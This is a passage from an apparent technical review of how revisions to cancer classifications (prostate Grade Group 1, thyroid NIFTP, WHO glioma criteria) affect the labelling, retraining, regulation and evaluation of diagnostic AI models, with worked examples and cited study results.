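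Vickers and colleagues also tested less favourable assumptions. Baranwal (2026), in *Redefining Grade Group 1 Prostate Disease May Reduce Prostate Cancer Deaths*, reports that close to 500 lives a year were still saved in one conservative scenario. Baranwal describes the minimum benefit needed as a 3% absolute increase in screening, while UCLA Health describes it as a 3% reduction in metastatic cancer. The second would be much harder to achieve, because screening prevents only some metastases.

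JAMA Network's *Prostate cancer mortality after relabeling low-grade prostate cancer as precancerous* puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the word "cancer". They would have to show that a new name would barely change the number of men screened, or that its other harms would offset the lives saved. That is a fair challenge to anyone whose only objection is that men would miss check-ups. But the case for renaming also depends on a prediction about behaviour, which a trial could test by randomly varying the wording of screening invitations.

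Other harms could be considerable. If each death prevented required 18 extra diagnoses, as in the European trial after 16 years, then 2,835 fewer deaths would mean about 51,000 more diagnoses a year. Many of these would be GG1. After the renaming they would no longer count as overdiagnosed cancer, but the men would still have had biopsies and would face years of check-ups. It is unclear how many check-ups they need, and *Projected Outcomes of Reduced-Biopsy Management of Grade Group 1 Prostate Cancer* points out that the effects of renaming depend on the follow-up that doctors recommend.

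Overtreatment can also fall without a name change. *Surgical Overtreatment Has Declined in Grade Group 1 Prostate Cancer* (Conroy, 2025) reports that GG1 cancers made up 32.4% of prostate removals in a US registry in 2010 and 7.8% in 2020. *Trends in Surgical Overtreatment of Prostate Cancer* attributes the decline to better diagnosis and wider use of active surveillance. This weakens the case for renaming GG1 to prevent unnecessary surgery, but it doesn't affect the argument about screening.

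### Better averages without better survival

Renaming could also change how pathologists grade. In the survey that CAP Today cites, 74% of pathologists were concerned that colleagues would upgrade borderline GG1 cases to GG2 to avoid being sued for missing a cancer. Survival statistics for both grades would then improve, although no patient would live longer.

This is the Will Rogers phenomenon. Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) named it after a joke attributed to the comedian, that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. Suppose six patients have the following chances of surviving ten years, and a new edition moves the patient with a 70% chance from the low-risk group to the high-risk group.

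| | Low-risk group | Average | High-risk group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old edition | 90, 80, 70 | 80 | 50, 40, 30 | 40 |
| New edition | 90, 80 | 85 | 70, 50, 40, 30 | 47.5 |

The patient who moved had the worst outlook in the first group but a better one than anyone in the second, so both groups' averages rise. The average for all six patients is 60 under either edition.

*Prostate Cancer and the Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Albertsen et al., 2005) shows how large the effect can be. Pathologists regraded biopsies from 1,858 Connecticut men about a decade after diagnosis, and the average Gleason score rose from 5.95 to 6.8. Among men with the same score, mortality appeared to be 28% lower under the new grades, even though the men and the number of deaths had not changed.

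The 2019 rule on intraductal carcinoma probably has a similar effect, because it moves some of the more dangerous GG1 cancers into a higher group. A developer who retrains a model on the new grades may find that the patients it grades GG1 do better than before, and wrongly conclude that the model has become better at predicting harm. Taking GG1 out of the cancer category would instead make survival appear to fall both among men with cancer and among men without it, because the reclassified men are at lower risk than the first group but at slightly higher risk than the second.

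### Three sets of grades and one set of outcomes

To avoid this error, researchers can grade the same patients in different ways and compare how well each grade predicts what happened to them. Fernandez-Mateos, Cresswell and colleagues did this in *Tumor evolution metrics predict recurrence beyond 10 years* (2024) for 250 men with high-risk or locally advanced prostate cancer from a British radiotherapy trial. The median follow-up was 12.5 years. In the trial as a whole, the cancer came back in 40% of the men.

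Each man had three grades. Pathologists at various hospitals assigned the first between 1997 and 2012, under older rules. One specialist assigned the second in 2017 and 2018 by regrading every biopsy under the 2014 criteria, without knowing the original grades or the outcomes. A deep learning program assigned the third. The researchers had trained it on outlines of individual glands, each labelled as normal, precancerous or Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5. They converted all the grades to the five Grade Groups.

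Only the program's groups differed significantly in time to recurrence (p = 0.023). The original grades had little relation to outcome. The specialist's grades predicted outcome somewhat better. Men in groups 2 and 3 did better than those in groups 4 and 5, but the outcomes of groups 4 and 5 were hard to tell apart. The regrading changed both the reader and the edition of the criteria, so we can't credit this modest improvement to the 2014 criteria alone.

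The program learned from expert categories, yet its grades predicted recurrence better than the experts' own, partly because of how it combined a man's biopsies. It averaged the grades of his slides, weighted by tumour area, and rounded down, so he could be in group 5 only if every slide was. Group 5 was the pathologists' largest group, and the program put many of those men in group 4, which separated men at higher risk from men at lower risk. Pathologists could apply the same averaging rule themselves, and nobody has shown that they would do worse than the program.

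The advantage is also uncertain. The program's result was significant and the specialist's wasn't, but the difference between them could be due to chance. The program's training slides came from the same trial, so it might do less well elsewhere. The study counted a rising PSA alone as recurrence, and none of the three sets of grades significantly predicted time to metastasis after adjustment for other factors. All the men had received radiotherapy and hormone treatment, so the study can't show which cancers would have been harmless without treatment.

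The slides contained information about metastasis that the grades left out. Fernandez-Mateos and colleagues used the program to measure how closely different Gleason patterns were mixed together within a biopsy, which isn't part of the grading criteria. Men with the most mixing had about twice the metastasis risk of men with the least, after adjustment for the specialist's grade.

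## Choose the target and update it when the classification changes

Training a model only to reproduce grades does little to make it use other information on the slide that might help predict metastasis. A developer who wants the model to use that information has to choose a different target, meaning what the model should predict. The target can differ from the available labels. For example, an archive may hold thousands of diagnoses when doctors want to know which tumours will spread.

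### Five possible targets

| Target | What it costs | What a revision does to it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panel's opinion | Several expert readings per case | Experts must reread the affected cases | The model learns any error the whole panel shares |
| One edition's criteria | Little, if routine reports already contain the diagnosis | Some labels become outdated, and a split category can't be converted | The model keeps applying an old definition under a current name |
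| A molecular test | Laboratory fees and enough stored tissue | The result stays valid but may no longer decide the category | The slide may show little trace of the result |
| The patient's outcome | Years of follow-up | Nothing directly | Treatment and other illnesses affect the outcome |
| Separate findings and a written rule | More details to record for each case | The developer rewrites the rule | Errors in the findings combine, and a new rule may need a finding nobody recorded |

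A panel's opinion and an edition's criteria are easy to confuse as targets because the same pathologists often supply the labels for both. The difference matters when other evidence contradicts the pathologists. Suppose every panel member calls a tumour an oligodendroglioma and sequencing then finds no 1p/19q codeletion. A developer keeps the label if the model is meant to predict the panel's opinion, but replaces it if the model is meant to apply the edition's criteria. The panel's opinion is the right target for a program that warns pathologists when their colleagues would disagree, as Adamson and Welch propose.

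Panels take a lot of expert time. The eight melanoma experts made 6,336 readings to label 792 lesions. In *PrionNER* (Dao, Ly and colleagues, 2026), two physicians marked clinical terms in research abstracts about prion disease, a rare brain disorder. The team meant to cover 772 abstracts but had time for only 317.

A diagnosis made under one edition's criteria is usually the cheapest target, because hospitals diagnose their patients anyway. But a stored diagnosis doesn't include the findings it was based on, which a developer may need after a revision.

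### Training on a gene score

Slides with outdated labels can still be used to train a model if the target is molecular. TCGA's thyroid labels predate NIFTP, so a model can't learn that category from them. In *Deep learning prediction of BRAF-RAS gene expression signature*, Dolezal, Trzcinska and colleagues (2020) instead trained a model on TCGA's slides to predict a score based on the activity of 71 genes. The score runs from −1, for tumours that resemble those with the BRAF V600E mutation, to +1, for tumours that resemble those with a RAS mutation.

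The team then applied the model, which had been trained without NIFTP labels, to slides with newer diagnoses from its own hospital in Chicago. The predicted score separated NIFTP from papillary carcinomas with an AUC of 0.99. It identified 97.9% of the NIFTPs and excluded 96.6% of the carcinomas. When the carcinomas were limited to those that also grow mainly as follicles, the AUC was 0.98 (the paper's abstract gives 0.97). A second model, trained directly on the Chicago diagnoses, identified 89.4% of the NIFTPs and excluded 89.7% of the other tumours. The comparison is uneven because the second model had only 115 training slides.

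The model seems to recognise RAS-like tumours, a group that includes NIFTP, adenomas and at least one kind of cancer, rather than NIFTP specifically. It gave all seven benign adenomas in the Chicago collection a RAS-like score. The collection had no examples of the invasive encapsulated variant, which often has the same mutations as NIFTP. Dolezal and colleagues also point out that their method can't assess the tumour's capsule. They therefore recommend the model as an aid to pathologists and not as a diagnosis in itself.

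Only one NIFTP had a BRAF-like score. On review, it contained a few papillae, so the panel's 2018 revision would have excluded it. If the papillae made up less than 1% of the tumour, the WHO's 2022 rule would have included it again. Its score would have stayed the same under both revisions. A molecular target doesn't change when the classification is revised, but someone still has to decide what each score means for the diagnosis.

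Other people also have to be able to measure the target. The weights of the 71 genes are unpublished, so the team couldn't calculate true scores for its own patients and used known mutations as a partial check. All 34 tumours with BRAF V600E had negative predicted scores, and all 21 with a RAS mutation had positive ones.

### Why outcome labels are hard to use

An outcome label records what later happened to the patient, such as metastasis or death. Revising the classification does not change whether a patient died, and outcomes are closer than diagnoses to what patients want to know. Adamson and Welch's objection to pathologists' labels could be read as a reason to choose outcomes as the target.

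Treatment changes patients' outcomes, so a model trained on those outcomes can underestimate how dangerous a tumour is. Suppose 100 tumours look aggressive and 100 look mild. Without treatment, 60 of the aggressive-looking tumours and 10 of the mild-looking ones would spread. Surgeons operate only on the aggressive-looking group and prevent 50 of those 60 from spreading. Ten tumours in each group then spread, and a model trained on these outcomes learns that appearance doesn't predict spread. A hospital that used the model to select patients for surgery could leave the most dangerous tumours in place. Similarly, in the 1990s, a program trained on hospital records learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

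Developers can give the model each patient's treatment as an extra input, but this works only if patients received different treatments and the records show why doctors chose them. Surgeons removed all 109 thyroid tumours in the study that led to the NIFTP category, so a model trained on those outcomes can't learn what happens when such a tumour is left in place. Men on active surveillance provide better evidence about untreated prostate cancer, although doctors choose low-risk men for surveillance and treat those whose cancer progresses.

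Follow-up also takes years. A patient with a ten-year outcome available in 2026 was diagnosed by 2016, received the treatments of that time, and has a slide scanned on an older scanner. Developers can use an earlier event as a substitute, but it may not lead to the outcome that matters. In the British radiotherapy trial, the program's grades predicted recurrence but didn't significantly predict metastasis.

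Harmless tumours produce very few events, such as recurrences, for a model to learn from. The thyroid panel's review of earlier studies found 2 recurrences in 352 cases. At that rate, a developer would need about 17,600 patients to collect 100 recurrences.

Many cancer patients die of something else first. Suppose doctors follow 1,000 elderly men with prostate cancer for ten years. Thirty die of the cancer, 400 die of other causes and 570 are still alive. If the developer labels the cancers of those 400 men "harmless", the risk of dying of the cancer is 3%. That is correct for this group, but the label depends partly on the men's hearts and lungs, which the slide doesn't show. If the developer drops the 400, the risk rises to 5%, because the remaining group contains every cancer death but not every man who was at risk. Survival analysis, the standard remedy, counts each man until he dies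 or leaves the study. It usually assumes that the men who died of other causes had the same cancer risk as those who remained, which may not be true of frail men.

For these reasons, outcomes are often more useful for checking a category, as in the British trial, than for training a model.

### Predict the findings and compute the category

The 2021 edition defines gliomas by a short list of findings, so a developer can train a model to predict each finding and then use a written rule to derive the diagnosis. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Modelling Histology and Molecular Markers for Cancer Classification*, came close to this design. They collected 3,578 slides from 1,054 cases in three public collections and used the stored marker results to relabel each case as a glioblastoma, an oligodendroglioma, a grade 4 astrocytoma or a lower-grade astrocytoma. Their rule simplifies the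 2021 criteria by counting every tumour without an IDH mutation as a glioblastoma. Among the 63 mild-looking tumours in Guo and colleagues' study, it would have mislabelled the 18 that were really paediatric types. A developer could correct the rule without rereading any slides, as long as the extra test results exist.

The model also predicts four findings from a stained slide. *Multi-task Learning of Histology and Molecular Markers for Classifying Diffuse Glioma* (Wang, Price and Li, 2023) describes an earlier version that used 940 TCGA cases.

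| Finding | AUC, 2023 version | AUC, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 0.920 | 0.950 |
| 1p/19q codeletion | 0.881 | 0.909 |
| Loss of CDKN2A/B | 0.772 | 0.760 |
| Necrosis or abnormal vessels | 0.945 | 0.981 |

The two versions were tested on different cases, so small differences between their results mean little. But a better design and more slides didn't improve the prediction of CDKN2A/B status, which suggests that the slide shows only weak signs of it. CDKN2A/B status decides the grade of an astrocytoma without necrosis or abnormal vessels. A single output of "grade 4 astrocytoma" would hide this weakness, whereas separate outputs let the doctor see which test to order.

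However, the model doesn't apply the rule to its own predictions. Its final layer learned the four diagnoses directly from the labels, and was right 78.6% of the time on the internal test data. The model can therefore predict an IDH mutation and still output "glioblastoma", a combination the 2021 edition rules out. A new edition would also require retraining that layer. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Hollon and colleagues that combines separate predictions into a diagnosis, but its training left out grade 4 astrocytoma.

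Applying the rule to probabilities takes a little arithmetic. Suppose a model gives a tumour a 0.9 chance of an IDH mutation, 0.1 of a codeletion, 0.4 of CDKN2A/B loss and 0.2 of necrosis or abnormal vessels. A grade 4 astrocytoma has the mutation, no codeletion and at least one of the last two findings. If the findings were independent of one another, then

P(grade 4 astrocytoma) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) × [1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.2)] = 0.42

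The same method gives 0.39 for lower-grade astrocytoma, 0.10 for glioblastoma and 0.09 for oligodendroglioma. If a future edition dropped CDKN2A/B from the definition, the developer would change one line of the rule without retraining anything. The term in square brackets would fall from 0.52 to 0.2, so the chance of grade 4 would become 0.16 and the chance of a lower grade 0.65.

The findings aren't independent. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite research in which more than 95% of patients with necrosis or abnormal vessels had no IDH mutation, so multiplying the separate probabilities can overstate how often these features occur with the mutation. A developer needs to check the combined probabilities against real cases, or train the model to predict whole combinations of findings.

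Storing measurements rather than judgements helps when the criteria change. A record of "papillae: 0.5%" would have remained usable through all the changes to the NIFTP criteria, unlike "papillae: acceptable". Recording the percentage of blasts in leukaemia has the same advantage. Even so, no record can include every finding a committee might later add.

### A sample specification

Developers should write down the target before anyone collects labels. For a glioma model, the specification might look like this:

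| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | IDH mutation, 1p/19q codeletion, loss of both copies of CDKN2A/B, and necrosis or abnormal vessels, each recorded as yes, no or unknown |
| Edition | WHO 2021, applied by a written rule with its own version number |
| Patients | Adults having their first operation for a diffuse glioma |
| Evidence for the labels | Sequencing or a copy-number test for the genetic findings. A positive IDH1 stain counts as a mutation, but a negative stain alone counts as "unknown" |
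| Evidence for the model | One stained slide |
| Readers | Three neuropathologists, who look for necrosis and abnormal vessels separately and without the genetic results. The dataset keeps all three answers |
| Exclusions | Recurrent or previously treated tumours, and tumours with an H3 mutation. The developer reports how many cases each exclusion removes |
| Intended decision | Which tumours the laboratory should sequence first |
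| Not intended for | Replacing the genetic tests or choosing treatment |
| Review | Whenever the WHO publishes a new edition |

The model is intended only to help set the order in which tumours are sequenced, because it is weak at predicting CDKN2A/B status. If it ranks a tumour too low, sequencing is delayed, but the patient still gets the test. "Unknown" needs to be a permitted answer because many old cases lack molecular tests, and excluding them would distort the collection.

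### The update procedure

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prostate biopsies graded under the 2014 rule and wants to adopt the 2019 rule, which counts intraductal carcinoma towards the grade if invasive cancer is also present. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Compare the rules line by line. Only one line differs, so a grade can change only if the biopsy contains both invasive cancer and intraductal carcinoma.
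2. Find the cases that the change could affect. In 4,000 biopsies there is no invasive cancer, and in another 3,700 the report explicitly rules out intraductal carcinoma. Those 7,700 labels are safe.
3. Relabel what the stored findings allow. Another 300 reports mention both conditions, and 200 of them contain enough detail to calculate the new grade.
4. Send the rest to experts. This means the 100 reports without enough detail and 2,000 that never mention intraductal carcinoma.
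5. Retrain the model on the new labels, together with a sample of unaffected cases so that it keeps what it had learned about them.
6. Keep the old labels, the old rule and the old model, each with its dates.

*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) automates most of these steps for rules that a computer can run. The affected cases are the records on which the old and new rules give different results. To avoid running the new rule on every record, the program checks whether an unchanged condition already settles the result. If a rule requires both A and B, and only B has changed, any record that fails A will still fail. This is why the 4,000 biopsies without invasive cancer keep their labels. If the rule requires either A or B, any record that meets A will still pass.

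The program then retrains the model with a loss made up of two parts:

total loss = loss on relabelled cases + λ × loss on a sample of safe cases

A larger λ holds the model closer to its old behaviour on the cases that didn't change.

Lamaakal tested the method on four large non-medical datasets: simulated mobile payments, US census records, network traffic, and scientific papers linked by citations. For each dataset, Lamaakal wrote a first rule and then made seven kinds of revision: moving a threshold, adding a condition, removing one, swapping "and" with "or", changing a relationship between records, returning to an earlier rule, and changing the rule and the data together. The main results are averages over the first five kinds.

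| Method | Accuracy | Affected records found | Records reprocessed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 82.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 s |
| Reprocess the records the model is least sure of | 90.1% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 226 s |
| Lamaakal's method | 92.3% | 94.6% | 14.7% | 179 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 100% | 993 s |

The method was half a percentage point less accurate but took less than a fifth of the time. More worryingly, it missed 5.4% of the affected records in the tests, although Lamaakal proves that the safety check never excludes an affected record if the program has sound information about how each label arose. Without the check, the method found 98.4% of the affected records but had to reprocess 38.9% of the collection, so the check seems to have excluded some records it shouldn't have.

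About 10.8% of the records actually changed label. In a collection of 10,000, the full method would leave about 58 outdated labels, and the version without the check would leave about 17. The version without the check is the better choice in medicine, because the missed records are the ones the revision affected.

Keeping old versions helped when a rule came back, as the 1% limit on papillae did for NIFTP. Lamaakal switched from one rule to a second, then a third, and then back to the first. The stored version took 146 seconds to regain 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.5% the first time. Full retraining reached only 84.8% when the first rule returned. This is hard to explain, because the same records with the same labels should have given roughly the original 91.4%.

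### Why pathology is harder

The method saves about 14 minutes of computing per update, but computing is rarely what takes the most time in pathology. At five minutes per biopsy, an expert would need 175 hours to read all 2,100 unresolved prostate biopsies once.

Lamaakal's rules also run on data already in the database. A computer can check whether a payment exceeds a threshold, but someone has to look at a thyroid tumour to judge whether its nuclei are abnormal enough. Lamaakal lists rules that need this kind of judgement among the method's limits, along with missing records of how labels arose and revisions that affect most of the collection. Glioma datasets can have all three problems.

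Experts make new errors when they reread cases, as the repeat readings in the skin study showed, and a developer could mistake these for effects of the new edition. To help tell the two apart, the experts can label each case under both editions, and the developer can include some cases that the revision doesn't affect and check how often their labels change.

Expert labels help most on cases that the revision affects. In a separate test with rules that a computer couldn't fully apply, Lamaakal compared ways of choosing 32 records for people to label. Choosing uncertain cases from the affected region gave an F1 score of 89.2%, compared with 85.8% for uncertain cases from anywhere and 83.5% for a random choice.

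Experts may also refine how they interpret the rule as they work. Dao and colleagues revised their labelling guide along the way, then applied the final decisions to the abstracts they had already labelled. Without that last step, labels in the same dataset would follow different versions of the guide.

### Relabel old cases or label new ones?

A developer with a fixed budget could keep the old labels and spend the money on labelling new cases. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) recommends this for photographs. Labelling new images produces more data, and the old images are still useful with their old labels.

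In one experiment, researchers used 50,000 wildlife photographs labeled by order (123 broad groups) and another 50,000 labeled by species (810 species). A model that had learned the orders and then trained only on the species-labeled photographs reached 73.6% accuracy. Training on both sets together raised this to 83.0%. The researchers then had the model guess the species in each order-labeled photograph, and they rejected or corrected guesses that didn't fit the known order. This raised accuracy to 84.3%, close to the 84.5% it would have reached with a species label on every photograph.

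The result depends on each new class fitting inside a single old one. When the team used street scenes whose new classes sometimes merged several old ones, the method for using old labels gave no gain over simple joint training (31.04 against 31.05). The 2021 revision of the glioma classification fits this condition even less well, because it moved tumours between categories. A method that assumed every old "astrocytoma, grade 2" was still some kind of astrocytoma would reject the correct answer for those that are now glioblastomas. A developer could replace the hierarchy with a list of the current diagnoses each old label might correspond to. This should recover some of the benefit, though a long list gives the model little help.

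Two other assumptions fit hospitals poorly. Lin and colleagues assume that relabelling an old case costs as much as labelling a new one, but stored test results can make relabelling nearly free. They also assume that the old and new images come from the same source. In a hospital, new cases often come from new scanners, so the model could use the scanner as a cue to which edition of the classification was used. A developer should therefore relabel at least some old cases, even when new ones are cheaper. Only the old cases have long follow-up, and for rare tumours relabelling them may be the only option.

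*CLEO* (2024) criticises Lin and colleagues' approach for storing all the old data and retraining on it to keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier. Hospitals usually keep their archives, so the criticism matters less to them than to a company that had only temporary access to a hospital's slides. After a revision, the model should forget the old answers for affected cases and keep its answers for the others. The two parts of Lamaakal's loss are meant to achieve this.

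### What regulators allow

A company that sells a diagnostic model may need permission to update it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their product. The plan describes specific future changes, the tests each must pass, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

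In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA says that a significant change outside the plan, or a change to the product's intended use, will probably need a new application. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, covers a parallel draft for all medical devices in *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*. Under that draft, changes should generally also stay within the "indications for use", which specify the condition and the patients the product is for. An FDA official told RAPS the same thing in an interview.

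In August 2026 IMDRF, an international group of regulators, reached similar conclusions. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) requires planned changes to stay within the original intended use and says a manufacturer that revises its plan will probably need authorisation again. The document isn't binding, and some countries may not accept such plans at all.

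Under these rules, a plan can cover retraining on more cases under the same edition, and perhaps a new threshold if the manufacturer can specify the range and the tests in advance. The rules don't seem to let a plan cover a new edition, because nobody can specify a definition that a committee hasn't written yet. A manufacturer in 2016, for example, could not have planned for the 2018 change to NIFTP. When a new edition changes what counts as cancer, the manufacturer should expect to submit a new application or a revised plan. Draft editions can help manufacturers prepare, and the test version of the WHO's breast volume gave them some warning.

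The performance tests can also block a correct update. IMDRF expects updated software to keep meeting the requirements that applied to the original. Suppose a grading program had to match expert grades on 95% of test biopsies, and a revision then changes 10% of the grades. A perfectly updated program would match only 90% of the old grades and fail. The plan should therefore require the updated program to agree with grades assigned under the edition it targets and to give stable results on cases the revision doesn't affect.

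These rules apply to changes the manufacturer makes, so a new edition of the classification doesn't trigger them. A program authorised in 2015 to detect papillary thyroid carcinoma could have kept flagging NIFTP as cancer after 2016, and the rules on modifications alone would not have required an update.

Predicting findings separately may make updates easier. A new definition of glioblastoma doesn't change the intended use of software that estimates the chance of an IDH mutation, and the hospital's pathologists can apply the new rule themselves. If the software applies the rule, the manufacturer has to assess a change to the rule as a modification. The FDA recommends telling users about each update, for example through a version history. For a diagnostic model, that history should list the edition of the classification each version uses, because two hospitals with the same software may adopt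 a new edition months apart. IMDRF's document allows for plans in which an update differs between sites, so a manufacturer could propose switching each hospital to the new edition when its pathologists adopt it.

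## Evaluate the model against a standard that moves

Developers have to score a model whether or not they have updated it. They do this by comparing its answers with a reference standard, meaning the answers that count as correct. In oncology, a committee can change those answers while the model and the patients stay the same.

### One model, two scores

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, of which 300 are cancer under the old edition. The model flags 270 of the 300 and 35 of the other 700. A revision then removes 60 of the 300 from the cancer category, including 54 that the model had flagged.

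| | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 270 | 216 |
| Cancers missed | 30 | 24 |
| Other cases flagged | 35 | 89 |
| Other cases cleared | 665 | 671 |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 88.7% |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that the model flags) | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Specificity (share of other cases that it clears) | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Positive predictive value (share of flagged cases that are cancer) | 88.5% | 70.8% |
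| Negative predictive value (share of cleared cases that are not cancer) | 95.7% | 96.5% |

The model gave the same 1,000 answers both times, so the changes follow from simple arithmetic. If the revision removes m cases from the cancer category and the model had flagged f of them, then

change in accuracy = (m − 2f) / all cases = (60 − 108) / 1,000 = −4.8 points

change in positive predictive value = −f / flagged cases = −54 / 305 = −17.7 points

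change in negative predictive value = (m − f) / cleared cases = 6 / 695 = +0.9 points

A revision that only removes cases from the cancer category therefore cannot raise the positive predictive value or lower the negative predictive value. Sensitivity can move either way. Here it stayed at 90% because the model had flagged 90% of the removed cases, the same share as for cancers overall. If it had flagged all 60, sensitivity would have fallen to 87.5%. If a paper reported only sensitivity, its results could fail to show any effect of the revision.

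Developers cannot re-evaluate the model just by adjusting the old results for the new number of cancers. The standard formula for this adjustment assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when a disease becomes rarer. In the example, the share of cancers falls from 30% to 24%. With the old sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 85.0%, but the real figure is 70.8%. The formula works when a hospital sees fewer patients with cancer, but it fails here because the revision moved 60 cases into the "not cancer" group and the model flags nine in ten of them.

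### Thyroid gene tests before and after NIFTP

Gene tests for thyroid nodules had this problem after 2016, when the noninvasive tumours now known as NIFTP stopped counting as cancer. Doctors examine a nodule by drawing out cells with a fine needle. *Preoperative Molecular Markers in Thyroid Nodules* (Sahli, Smith and colleagues, 2018) reports that 20% to 30% of these samples look neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant. Surgeons often remove such nodules just to get a diagnosis, and two commercial tests are meant to spare patients that operation. Afirma measures the activity of a set of genes and returns "benign" or "suspicious". ThyroSeq mainly detects mutations and other genetic changes linked to cancer.

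The original versions predate the change. *Molecular Signature of Indeterminate Thyroid Lesions* reports that in Afirma's 2012 validation study, by Alexander and colleagues, the test flagged 78 of 85 cancers and cleared 93 of 180 benign nodules. Its positive predictive value was therefore 47% and its negative predictive value 93%. In a 2014 study of 143 nodules, ThyroSeq's second version had a positive predictive value of 83% and a negative predictive value of 96%.

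Later studies counted the NIFTPs, so the same test results can be scored both ways. *Noninvasive Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma and the Afirma Gene-Expression Classifier* (Wong, Angell and colleagues, 2016) examined 63 surgically removed nodules that Afirma had classified as suspicious. Pathologists had diagnosed 22 as carcinomas, including 14 of the type later renamed NIFTP. *Usage trends and performance characteristics of a "gene expression classifier"* (Samulski, LiVolsi and colleagues, 2016) reported on Afirma at a Philadelphia hospital, and Valderrabano and colleagues (2017) reported on ThyroSeq's second version. *Performance of a Multigene Genomic Classifier in Thyroid Nodules With Indeterminate Cytology* (Steward, Carty and colleagues, 2018) validated the third version on 257 nodules from ten centres.

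The table gives each predictive value first with NIFTP counted as cancer and then with NIFTP counted as benign. Most of the second figures are recalculations from the published counts.

| Study | Test | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Afirma | 35% → 13% | Not measured |
| Samulski and colleagues | Afirma | 39% → about 29% | 81% → 81% |
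| Valderrabano and colleagues | ThyroSeq, version 2 | 42% → 33% | 91% → 94% |
| Steward and colleagues | ThyroSeq, version 3 | 68% → 57% | 97% → 97% |

The pattern matches the 1,000-case example. Positive predictive values fall by 9 to 22 percentage points, while negative predictive values stay level or rise slightly. In Steward and colleagues' study, all 11 NIFTPs tested positive, so counting them as benign also lowers specificity from 81% to 77%.

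Silaghi and colleagues cite a larger fall for ThyroSeq's second version, from 83% to 29%, and a fall from 47% to 38% for Afirma. The starting values come from the original validation studies. ThyroSeq's value would fall that far only if 23 of its 35 correct positive results were NIFTPs. Silaghi and colleagues' table lists no published NIFTP count for either validation study, so both lower values are presumably based on an estimate. The smaller fall for Afirma makes sense, though, because its positive results already included many benign nodules, so NIFTPs made up a smaller share of them.

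### A figure that can't be right

Khan and Zeiger (2020), in *Thyroid Nodule Molecular Testing*, report that Afirma's negative predictive value fell from 96% to 81% when the NIFTP category was applied to Samulski and colleagues' nodules. If the test results stayed the same, the value could not have fallen. Reclassifying a tumour that tested negative turns a missed cancer into a correct result, and reclassifying one that tested positive doesn't affect the negative predictive value.

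The 81% also appears in Sahli and colleagues' review, which Zeiger co-wrote two years earlier. That review counts NIFTP as malignant to get 81%, so the figure can't be the result of counting NIFTP as benign. The published counts support this. Samulski and colleagues report three false negatives, and the other figures in Sahli and colleagues' table imply that surgeons removed 16 nodules that Afirma had classified as benign, which leaves 13 correct results out of 16, or 81%.

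The source of the 96% is unclear. The two figures may cover different sets of nodules, because Afirma called 145 nodules benign at that hospital and surgeons left most of them in place. If all the nodules left in place were harmless, the negative predictive value would be 142 out of 145, or 98%. Which nodules are counted therefore matters much more here than how NIFTP is classified. The 81% is based on only 16 nodules, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 93%.

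Most studies of these tests have the same gap. Across 25 studies of Afirma, Silaghi and colleagues found that surgeons had removed 85% of the nodules with suspicious results but only 23% of those with benign results. Doctors often had another reason to worry about the nodules they removed despite a benign result, so those nodules are probably more dangerous than the ones they left alone.

Pooled results can mislead in a similar way. Silaghi and colleagues report a specificity of 0.75 for ThyroSeq's second version across nine studies, and 0.60 when NIFTP counts as benign. The lower figure comes only from studies that reported their NIFTPs. Specificity was also 0.60 when the reviewers kept only the studies without industry ties and did not change how they counted NIFTP. Much of the apparent effect of the revision could therefore come from the choice of studies. To isolate the effect, researchers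 have to score the same nodules' test results under both the old and the revised classification.

### Cancer, or a tumour that needs surgery?

Steward and colleagues published their study two years after the renaming but still grouped NIFTP with cancer, because guidelines recommend removing both. Yuri Nikiforov, who led the renaming, co-authored the study. The grouping is consistent with the renaming because a tumour can need surgery without being a cancer. *A Thyroid Genetic Classifier Correctly Predicts Benign Nodules with Indeterminate Cytology* likewise sorts nodules into "surgical" and "nonsurgical". Its surgical group includes NIFTP and tumours of uncertain malignant potential, and 78 of the 100 nodules the test flagged were in that group. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Cell-Block-Based Targeted BRAF and RAS Testing* instead counts NIFTP as non-malignant.

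The predictive values in these papers are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Which one to use depends on the decision the test is meant to support. Wong and colleagues argue that Afirma correctly classifies NIFTP as suspicious, because a pathologist can rule out invasion only after a surgeon has removed the tumour. For a doctor deciding whether to operate, 22 of their 63 suspicious results were useful. For a surgeon deciding whether to remove the whole thyroid, the better number is 8 of 63, since removing one lobe is usually enough for a NIFTP. Nearly half of the patients had all or nearly all of the thyroid removed in the first operation, though some had other reasons.

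Whether a patient "needs surgery" depends on treatment guidelines, which also change, so a study that uses this as its standard should name the guideline and its date.

Retraining may not recover the lost points. Jeon, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of Reclassification on Thyroid Nodules with Architectural Atypia*, reviewed 384 surgically removed nodules from a hospital in Seoul. Reclassifying 39 of them as NIFTP lowered the share of malignant nodules from about 42% to 31%. But nothing the doctors recorded before surgery separated NIFTPs from cancers. Ultrasound showed suspicious features in 51% of the NIFTPs, 54% of the cancers and 36% of the benign nodules. A model that has only this information will probably keep flagging NIFTPs even if it is retrained on up-to-date labels.

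### How an outdated test set hides the problem

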